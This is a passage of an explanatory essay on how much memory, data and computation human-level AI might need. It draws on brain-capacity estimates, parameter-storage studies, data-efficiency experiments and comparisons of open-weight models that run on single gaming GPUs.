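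Peek's books alone would fit within the 10 GB limit, since they come to only 1.1 GB at 1 bit per letter. But absorbing that much at 10 bits per second would have taken 28 years without a pause. His case therefore conflicts more with Zheng and Meister's limit on speed than with Byrnes's original limit on size. Zheng and Meister are sceptical of photographic memory, since anyone who had it should win every memory contest.

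| Estimate | What it counts | Size | Compared with a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What people recognise or recall in tests | about 0.1 GB | 0.4% |
| Zheng and Meister | A century of learning at 10 bits per second, plus the genome | about 5 GB | 16% |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Everything an adult brain has learned | 10 GB or less | up to 31% |
| Byrnes, 2024 | The same, after the evidence from savants | 100 GB or less | up to 3 times |
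| Bartol and colleagues, applied to 10¹⁴ synapses | Distinguishable strengths | about 60 TB | about 1,800 times |
| One byte per synapse | Every synapse as a parameter | 100 TB | about 3,100 times |

The new limit is four times the memory of the RTX 4090, the card in Byrnes's claim. Because he offers the limit as a ceiling, the knowledge may still fit on the card, but his argument no longer shows that it does. A gaming PC can also hold 128 GB of ordinary memory, though the processor reads it at less than 100 GB per second, so going through 100 GB would take more than a second. That delay may not matter much if most knowledge goes unused most of the time, as Byrnes suspects. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that the brain doesn't search its whole memory for every thought.

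Byrnes's other correction distinguished capacity from content. An LLM with 10¹¹ randomly initialized parameters that has been trained on only one word has enormous capacity and almost no content. He came to think that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and distilling it into a small one than by training a small one from scratch.

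He kept his headline probabilities anyway. The change from 10 GB to 100 GB fell within the margin he had allowed, and he had already lowered his confidence because of doubts about memory. His AI would have to keep learning while it worked, so it could not discard all the spare hypotheses. But he guessed that they matter for fewer than 1% of the signals between neurons, and that a much smaller store, arranged for fast access, could handle the rest. He has no measurement to support the 1% figure, and the claim that a running AI can do without most of the brain's capacity depends heavily on it.

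### Does compact storage cost computation?

Jacob Cannell agrees that the brain's information content is probably far below 100 terabytes but denies that this reduces the hardware needed. In his view, efficient circuits are never compact. In his example, a small neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene, but the program must then use all of the network's parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A larger table or tree takes more memory but lets the program go straight to the few entries it needs. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table, so compressing its contents would save memory but greatly increase the computation for each thought.

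Keeping the brain's format would also take a lot of hardware. Cannell estimated that 100 RTX 4090s would supply enough memory bandwidth, but together they hold only 2.4 terabytes, and storing a byte for every synapse would take more than 4,000. He estimated that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, also because of memory.

Byrnes replies that if the brain spreads its information out to save computation, it should get far more thinking from each operation than GPT-3 does. But the previous section's comparison put the two about level, or GPT-3 ahead on Byrnes's figures. Cannell answers that the brain's size let it learn language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. He also thinks people are too capable to have stored only a hundredth of what an LLM stores. Byrnes attributes human ability mostly to how people learn and work things out when they don't already know how to do something. He accepts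 that some of this skill may be stored knowledge built up from varied experience, but thinks most of it is not.

If Cannell is right that a large memory lets a model learn from less data, that memory matters most during learning, and a gaming PC might be able to run only a model distilled from one too large for the PC to train. Ordinary training methods commonly need about 16 bytes per parameter because they store recent adjustments as well as the parameters themselves, so 32 GB is enough to train only about 2 billion parameters.

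### How much a parameter holds

Researchers can measure how much information a language model stores much more directly than they can for a brain. In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose the birth dates, universities and employers at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

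In "How much do language models memorize?" (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. The models memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, partly because Morris and colleagues counted everything the parameters retained, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts in a form the model could produce. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the amount memorised only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they were full, then relied more on general patterns.

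Most of the 16 or 32 bits in a parameter evidently don't store knowledge, so developers can round parameters to fewer bits, a process called quantization. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer (2023) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with up to 176 billion parameters. For a given amount of memory, they nearly always got the best results from 4-bit parameters, because the space saved allowed a larger model. At 3 bits, the loss of accuracy outweighed that gain.

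Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that, for a model of a given size, rounding the parameters does more damage when the model was trained on more data. Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost nothing when rounded to 8 bits, but at 4 bits they held only about 0.7 bits of fact per parameter. Developers can avoid some of this damage by training with rounded parameters from the start. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that models whose parameters could only be −1, 0 or 1 matched 16-bit models at sizes of about 3 billion parameters and up.

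### Filling a 32 GB card

Suppose an RTX 5090 holds nothing but a language model with 4-bit parameters, ignoring the few gigabytes of working space it would need in practice. Its memory has 2.56 × 10¹¹ bits, so

parameters = 2.56 × 10¹¹ / 4 = 64 billion

stored facts = 64 billion × 0.7 bits = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 5.6 GB

If a fact takes 50 bits, the card can hold about 900 million facts, while Landauer's 10⁹ bits would be 20 million. The card can also store slightly more than Zheng and Meister think anyone could need. But it could not hold 10 GB of facts in this way, let alone 100 GB. With 8-bit parameters, it would hold half as many parameters, each storing 2 bits, for a total of still only 8 GB. Knowledge up to Byrnes's original limit would fit on the card only if the AI stored it more compactly than these LLMs did.

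An ordinary LLM reads all its parameters each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of one. The card can read its whole memory 56 times a second, so it could produce 56 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, per second. That is about 15 times the speed of speech. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the arithmetic uses only about 3% of the card's peak 16-bit speed, and the processor spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory. Current models often generate long passages of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take three minutes. Some models read only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model that read a tenth of them could run up to ten times faster on the same card.

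### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy has proposed leaving most of the knowledge out. In June 2025 he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It would run all the time on a personal computer, use tools readily, and pass difficult questions to larger models elsewhere. In his example, the core hasn't stored the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it vaguely recognises the name and can look the date up. He later suggested that a good core might eventually need only a billion parameters, which would take up half a gigabyte at 4 bits each.

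A core of 4 billion parameters would take 2 GB, and an RTX 5090 could read it almost 900 times a second. The facts could stay on a disk. The text of the English Wikipedia compresses to roughly 25 GB, which any new gaming PC can store. If reasoning can exist without most of the knowledge, the dispute over 10 GB or 100 GB would matter much less.

Several experiments suggest that a language model's ability to recall facts is at least partly separate from its ability to reason. Tian Jin and colleagues (2023) shrank language models and found that they became noticeably worse at recalling facts after losing more than 30% of their parameters, but could still use information in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's parameters that they associated with memorisation. The model became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it kept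 most of its logical reasoning and could still answer questions when given the relevant text.

A model that can look things up can get by with far fewer parameters. DeepMind's RETRO, which has 7.5 billion parameters and a searchable database of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But predicting text is not the same as reasoning, and some of RETRO's advantage came from finding passages that overlapped with the test text.

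Evidence from human experts suggests that an AI at von Neumann's level might need much more built-in knowledge than a core that answers everyday questions. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct it far better than a beginner, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Masters remember many familiar patterns and use them to decide what is worth thinking about. A scientist who had to look up every such pattern would not know what to search for.

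Jin and Merullo also worked with models that had already learned from enormous amounts of text. A model can apparently lose many of its facts and still reason, but nobody has shown that it could have learned to reason without training on that much text.

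## Why do AI models need far more data than people, and what would closing the gap cost?

Children learn to talk and reason from far less language than any LLM is trained on. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and the largest training sets for openly released models now reach 40 trillion, about 300,000 times what the child has heard. The estimate for the child may even be too high. Judging from recordings, young children hear a few million words a year from adults, which would add up to only tens of millions by age 12.

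Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) collects these figures and similar ones for games. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating about 18 years' worth of human *StarCraft II* games. By Knoche's calculation, it then played itself for about 13,300 years to reach the game's top league. A person can become competitive in under a year.

Knoche thinks most of the gap in data between people and LLMs comes from unfair comparisons, from training small models on a great deal of text, and from a kind of mental rehearsal that LLMs lack. He says most of the known ways to close the gap use more computation. He therefore argues against inferring, from how little data people need, that the brain has a much better learning algorithm that might also need much less computation.

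### What else a child takes in

Words are a small part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as the text of a large LLM. Knoche thinks LeCun overestimated how much each nerve fibre carries. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second for each of roughly a million fibres per eye, and the second eye adds perhaps 20%, because both see mostly the same scene. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds:

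visual information = 10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

If a token of text carries about 4 bits, 40 trillion tokens carry 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received 15 times as much information as the LLM.

Byrnes replied that people who are born blind or are deafblind are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. He recalled, without checking, that sight makes up more than 99% of sensory data, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5%. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the same point more cautiously in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

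| What one counts | Child by age 12 | Compared with an LLM's 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens | 300,000 times less |
| Signals from the eyes | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 times more |
| Senses other than sight and hearing, by Byrnes's percentages | under 1.2 × 10¹³ bits | at least 13 times less |
| Information that affects behaviour, at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second | 2 × 10⁹ bits | 80,000 times less |

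Knoche guesses that adding hearing, touch, balance and the sense of posture would double the visual total. If so, a deafblind child gets far more data than Byrnes allows. Children also learn a good deal about objects and causes through touch. But if a child can lose most sensory data and still reach normal intelligence, the amount of sensory data can't explain why people learn from so few words. Byrnes added that a fair count would include the images that developers use to train frontier models.

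Children also choose what to explore and whom to ask. Gwern notes that always picking the most informative question could in theory reduce the data a learner needs by enough to explain the whole gap, but the experiences children choose don't look especially informative. Careful teaching doesn't seem to explain it either. Knoche points out that children pick up most things without a curriculum, and that adults become fluent in a language faster by living among its speakers than by taking classes.

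### Learning before the test begins

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after more than fifteen years of learning to see, move and predict other people. Knoche compares those years to the long first stage of an LLM's training, and the driving lessons to fine-tuning. A trained LLM can likewise often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. The players in Dubey and colleagues' altered video games did badly because they could no longer use what they already knew.

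A recent result supports him. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This suggests that, with enough earlier training, a neural network can learn a new game from as little experience as a person.

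The run cost about $17,000, while the human players earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The run also relied on OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. When Astra could use only the notes it had saved, its best score fell from nearly 100% to 62.7%. ARC Prize notes that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Counting actions also leaves out what Astra learned in training.

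Byrnes had used driving as an example, but he objected to Knoche's reading of it. He agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's training data is unfair. But he claims that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

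Knoche answers that a driving model has to fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. He gives a 60% probability that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would need over a thousand times the car computer's memory. Two years is about 17,500 hours, several hundred times what the teenager needs. The memory limit in cars can't fully explain why nobody has built Byrnes's learner, because a company could run one in a data centre and test it in a simulator. Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but expects them to resemble present methods and to need more computation.

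### The brain as a very large model

Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of text. DeepMind researchers described this in 2022 with a scaling law named after their model Chinchilla. It predicts the loss *L*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

A corrected fit by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a company gets the lowest loss for its budget by increasing parameters and data together. Companies often train a small model on even more text than this, because a small model is cheaper to run.

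Knoche argues that evolution worked under a different limit, because an animal's short life restricted the data it could learn from, whereas extra synapses required only more energy. The result was an enormous model trained on little data, which would be an inefficient use of computing power but a good way to learn quickly. He treats each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses as one parameter, but acknowledges that the true equivalence is uncertain.

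If he is right, a computer would have to be very large to learn from as little data as a person does. Ordinary training needs 16 bytes per parameter, so training a model with 150 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 75,000 RTX 5090s. Distillation could shrink the model only after it had been trained.

By this formula, size seems to be only part of the explanation. Adding parameters shrinks the term with *N* but leaves the term with *D* unchanged. By the corrected fit, an infinitely large model could match the loss of the smallest Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion. That is 170 times less text, but still about 700 times what a child hears. Matching the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, would take 1.4 trillion tokens, only 11 times fewer than it was trained on. The formula describes one type of network reading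 mostly new text, and nobody has tested it near the size of a brain. But explaining human learning with it would require something else, such as innate assumptions, the other senses or a better algorithm.

Byrnes concedes that the large-brain account "hangs together" but doesn't believe it. He notes that brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of an LLM. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he had already doubted that the brain's memory capacity is large enough for this explanation. He also thought the explanation fitted poorly with evidence that people's skills level off, since a huge model with little training should still be able to improve a lot with practice.

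Gwern suggests that brains are extremely oversized networks that learn in very large, noisy steps, perform poorly for a long time, and then settle on solutions that generalise well. He expects training AI models this way to save both data and computation, which would suit small budgets better, though the network would still need a great deal of memory. His proposal is a hypothesis and doesn't include results from a trained model.

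### Training on a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge aims to find ways to train with less data and to make results from models more likely to apply to people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

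*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules let entrants go through the text up to ten times but set no limit on computation. In the 2025 round, the best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words. The hidden words changed throughout training, so the same text provided new exercises. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. The organisers' analysis of the 2024 round found that entries using more training computation tended to score higher.

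These models are small enough to train at home. Training a 100-million-parameter model on ten passes through 100 million words takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about an hour on an RTX 5090 at its peak 16-bit rate. But many of the tests concern grammar, such as telling a correct sentence from a slightly altered, incorrect one. A high score shows that a model can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but not that it can learn to reason from them as a 12-year-old does.

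Other experiments test how far computation can replace text. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit falls quickly. Four passes take as much computation as one pass through four times the text, so repeating text up to four times saves data without requiring more computation. With more passes, an ordinary model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

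*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes over the training text with larger models, regularization and ensembles. Regularization penalises a model for fitting its training text too closely. An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained models so that their mistakes partly cancel out. With 200 million tokens of text, these techniques together needed 5.17 times less data than the ordinary method.

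That figure is an extrapolation. The researchers trained models and ensembles of increasing size, fitted a curve to the falling loss, and calculated where it would level off with unlimited computation. They also distilled an ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

In the public contest *NanoGPT Slowrun*, everyone gets the same 100 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, did as well as an ordinary model normally would with a billion tokens. The researchers reached this tenfold saving in data within a few weeks of starting.

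One pass of that ensemble through the text takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By Chinchilla's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens would have 50 million parameters and take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The ensemble therefore uses around 36 times more computation even with a single pass, and the contest encourages many passes. An RTX 5090 at its peak rate could complete one pass in 14 hours, so a hobbyist willing to wait could do this kind of training. But the largest training sets are 40,000 times larger, and models trained on only a billion tokens are far from human-level.

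Computation can also produce new text from old. Knoche describes a 2025 experiment in which Zitong Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a training set, taught a model to write one from the other, and added its output to the training text. This improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more real text would have. The models they trained this way had 3 and 6 billion parameters. Finding related documents, training the model to write, and generating the new text all took extra computation.

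### Practice in the imagination

A person can imagine the result of an action without trying it. Programs do something similar in model-based reinforcement learning. They first learn to predict how their surroundings respond, then practise using those predictions. Knoche regards this as the main algorithmic difference between LLMs and brains.

His best example is DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025). It learned to predict the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only in imagined games. It went on to collect diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of decisions in sequence. An earlier program that copied human players did worse with 100 times as much data. In another test, only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the players' key presses, and Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

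EfficientZero V2 (2024) plays old Atari games after about two hours of practice. Before each move, it tries out a small set of actions in its learned model of the game, spending most of its effort on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes past games using what it has learned since, and learns more from them. Knoche reports that, on a scale where 1 is the human score, its average over 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

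Despite its average score, EfficientZero V2 failed badly at some games. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26. In *Asterix* it scored about 62,000, compared with 8,500 for a person, but in *Private Eye*, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000. It did best in fast games that reward players constantly and worst in games where a player must explore a large area or wait a long time for a result. Knoche attributes the failures to missing knowledge, since people start a game with ideas about what is worth exploring.

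Byrnes doubts that such programs learn as efficiently as their hours of play suggest. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would still count all 40 million even if later work showed that it could have played 100 real games and imagined the rest. People who replay a memory or play chess in their heads stop paying much attention to their surroundings, so imagined practice mostly replaces real experience. When a commenter asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than life, Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

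Their disagreement depends partly on the question being asked. A robot company that can collect only a few hours of data would care most about EfficientZero V2's two hours. The imagined practice also affects how large a computer is needed, because the program has to compute every imagined move.

### Getting better at a board game

LLMs can also learn without changing their parameters, by writing notes and reading them later. Epoch used EBR-bench to test whether this helps. In this benchmark, a model repeatedly plays the first five days of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based adventure game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and players can complete up to 21 objectives. The models get the rules and are told to use the early playthroughs for learning, because only the last few count.

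Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. An experienced person had completed 20 objectives, far more than any model. The models tired their characters out by ignoring nearby threats, and they tried few of the available decks of cards. Even a guide with an expert's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

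Newer models do learn from practice. For *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI began comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, to separate learning from initial skill. In July 2026, the gain from longer practice was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with the longer practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch attributes the improvement to better notes, although outside auditors thought the set-up still made learning harder than necessary.

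With the release of GPT-6 Astra, average scores rose above the median of Epoch's human players, 13 of whom had finished the experiment. Much of Astra's first result came from a single card that let it avoid managing fatigue and travel. The best human player used the same card, but Epoch banned it so the test would measure more than one trick. Extra practice still helps only up to a point. Epoch stopped running 18 playthroughs because the additional ones cost a lot and improved scores very little.

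### Has anyone saved both data and computation?

A few methods have reduced the amount of text models need. Knoche cites a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a language model on moving patterns before showing it any text. Simple rules generated the patterns on a grid, and the model had to work out each rule to predict what came next. After training on 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also did better than a model that had first read 1.6 billion tokens of web text. However, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that earlier work on this kind of training had not explicitly compared methods at equal computation both when text is scarce and when it is plentiful. Knoche also mentions Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting parameters, as a real improvement.

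These savings are below a factor of two or are hard to compare. The larger savings in data, from ensembles, rewritten text and imagined practice, have all taken more computation. Knoche expects this trade-off to continue as researchers use up the easy improvements. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case. It learns from very little data but needs unlimited computation. Knoche concludes that training a human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can supply, though he thinks the finished model could plausibly run on one.

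There is good evidence that the methods people have tried need more computation to learn from less data, but a method nobody has found yet might not. The slowrun's entrants could use as much computation as they liked, and in their first weeks they cut the data needed by a factor of ten, out of a gap of several hundred thousand. If more computation were all that was missing, they should be able to get much closer to a child's data efficiency. Their results so far give some support to Byrnes's view that today's algorithms lack something important, but they don't show that the missing part would take little computation to run. Byrnes bases his low estimate mainly on the brain's computation, not on how little data people need.

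## What can models that run on home computers do now?

Anyone with a good gaming PC can download an open-weight LLM, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without an internet connection. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the strongest models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### Epoch's comparison

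Epoch first worked out how large a model each card could hold. Parameters rounded to 4 bits take about 0.54 bytes each in practice. Running the model with 8,000 tokens of text takes about 7 GB more, and the supporting software takes another 2 GB. That leaves room for roughly 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 could fit 59 billion if it held only the parameters.

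Epoch then collected scores on four measures. GPQA-Diamond contains very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects. On LM Arena, users vote for the better of two answers, and the site converts the votes into a rating like those used in chess. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests, including GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For each measure, Epoch fitted one trend line to the best home models and another to the frontier models, then calculated the average distance between the lines. Home models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on the index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena.

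Scores from Epoch's data show how much the choice of test matters. Each cell gives the home model's score first.

| Home model | Earlier frontier model | Time between releases | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4, 15 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months | 57.5% / 54% | 71% / 75% | 1,258 / 1,340 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 5 months | 43% / 60% | 67% / 77% | 1,363 / 1,367 |
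| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | o1 (December 2024) | 7 months | 74% / 75% | 82% / 84% | no score / 1,398 |

Microsoft's Phi 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions, but users rated it slightly below the GPT-4 of June 2023. Google's Gemma 3 was about as popular with users as a Claude model from five months earlier, but did much worse on the science questions. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than it estimates.

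The comparison also assumed short conversations. Models that reason at length before answering could already produce 20,000 tokens at a time, and keeping track of that many would take about 16 GB, half an RTX 5090's memory. By Epoch's formula, the largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters.

### The position in late 2026

Epoch's data end in August 2025. Later comparisons rely mostly on Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and often revises its index. The company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

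Alibaba's next big improvement at this size, Qwen 3.8 27B, came in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing". Its score of 52 tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models that OpenAI released in July, and came within a point of an open model with 753 billion parameters. The leading model that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

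Qwen3.8 27B was still near the top of its size class in November. It scored 303 on a newer scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, just behind Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306. K2 Horizon has only 7 billion parameters but scored 263, higher than Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 254.

Home models have fallen further behind larger models on harder tests. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three models, scored 59 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 was 88% of that. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Sol 47 and Qwen 34, or 72% of Sol's score. The later version includes AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a private test of long business tasks. Because the test is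 private, developers can't easily prepare a model for it.

Two companies already had models scoring above 50 in early June, so Qwen3.8 27B reached that level at least two months after the frontier did. The scores don't give an exact lag, but together with the eight-month lag in April and the wider gap on harder tests, they make a lag of several months to a year plausible. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so matching Sol would no longer mean matching the frontier.

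Much of the progress comes from better software and training, since the hardware has hardly changed. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compared models that run on the same laptop with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024 the best was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on one version of the index. Two years later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with fewer than half as many parameters, few enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The article describes this trend as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index is made of test scores, so doubling the score doesn't mean doubling intelligence.

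### Long tasks on a single card

Artificial Analysis tests Qwen3.8 27B on cloud computers, which have more memory than home computers. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the model on several gaming cards and reports that its 4-bit parameters take about 17 GB. With one popular program, an RTX 5090 wrote 20 tokens a second and could handle only 32,000 tokens of text at once, out of the model's maximum of 262,000. Another program was almost three times as fast and allowed about 38,000 tokens. A third accepted the full 262,000, but the first word then took up to half an hour to appear, which the testers suspected was due to a bug.

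Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that the model wrote an average of 67,000 tokens per task in the index, including 48,000 of reasoning. That would take nearly an hour at 20 tokens a second, or about 20 minutes with the faster program. It is also more text than either program could hold in context, so the model might have to discard or summarise part of its work. Tom's Hardware ran the model with its full context at good speeds on two RTX 5090s, but that machine would cost more than $13,000.

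Some developers don't expect small models to handle long tasks alone. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters and runs on an RTX 5090. Business Standard's *Nvidia launches 30B open-weight AI model for agentic tasks* says Nvidia designed the model for repetitive steps, such as using tools and checking results, while a larger model makes the plan. Karpathy's cognitive core would also pass hard problems to a larger model elsewhere.

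Home models are thus useful for many jobs without being human-level. Multiple-choice science questions test only a small part of a capable person's work. Still, if developers can shrink a frontier ability to fit on a gaming card in about a year, Byrnes's three-year grace period may be a reasonable allowance for shrinking a human-level AI, provided that such an AI can be compressed as well as today's models.

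### Open models that need a larger machine

Epoch AI has also measured the lag for open models of any size, including those too large for a home computer. From January to late May 2026, the best of these were an average of four months behind the best closed models. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it was not clearly worse on Epoch's combined measure of ability. Requiring a higher score would increase the lag to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

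Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has about halved with each new era of LLMs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests of coding, research and office work. The researchers still preferred a closed Claude model for their own work, even over an open model that scored higher.

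Most of the leading open models are far too large for a gaming PC. The 753-billion-parameter model in Willison's comparison would take about 400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so its parameters alone would need the memory of thirteen RTX 5090s. Anyone may download such a model, but running it at a useful speed requires a small company's budget or a rented server.

### How small models became good

Developers can train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla's rule of thumb recommends for its size. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 90 times the recommended amount. Training this way requires a data centre. By the usual formula, Llama's training took 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 would need more than a century to perform at its peak 16-bit rate. The method doesn't require a larger model first, although developers often use one to select or write some of the training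 text.

Small models also gain a lot from writing out their reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8 27B falls from 34 to 20 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used to compare it with Luna. On a still harder version, in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, it falls from 20 to 10. Reasoning partly makes up for a small model's fewer parameters by using more computation for each answer. A home computer has plenty of spare capacity for arithmetic, but the user has to wait longer.

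The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a small model can learn to reason without a large teacher. Its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, described two ways of training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Direct reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on a mathematics competition for school students. Fine-tuning it on examples generated by R1, a method called distillation, brought it to 73% and took much less computation for the smaller model. In Epoch's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's ordinary version. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer version of R1 scored 61%, about twice GPT-4's score in 2023, although GPT-4 was probably more than 200 times larger.

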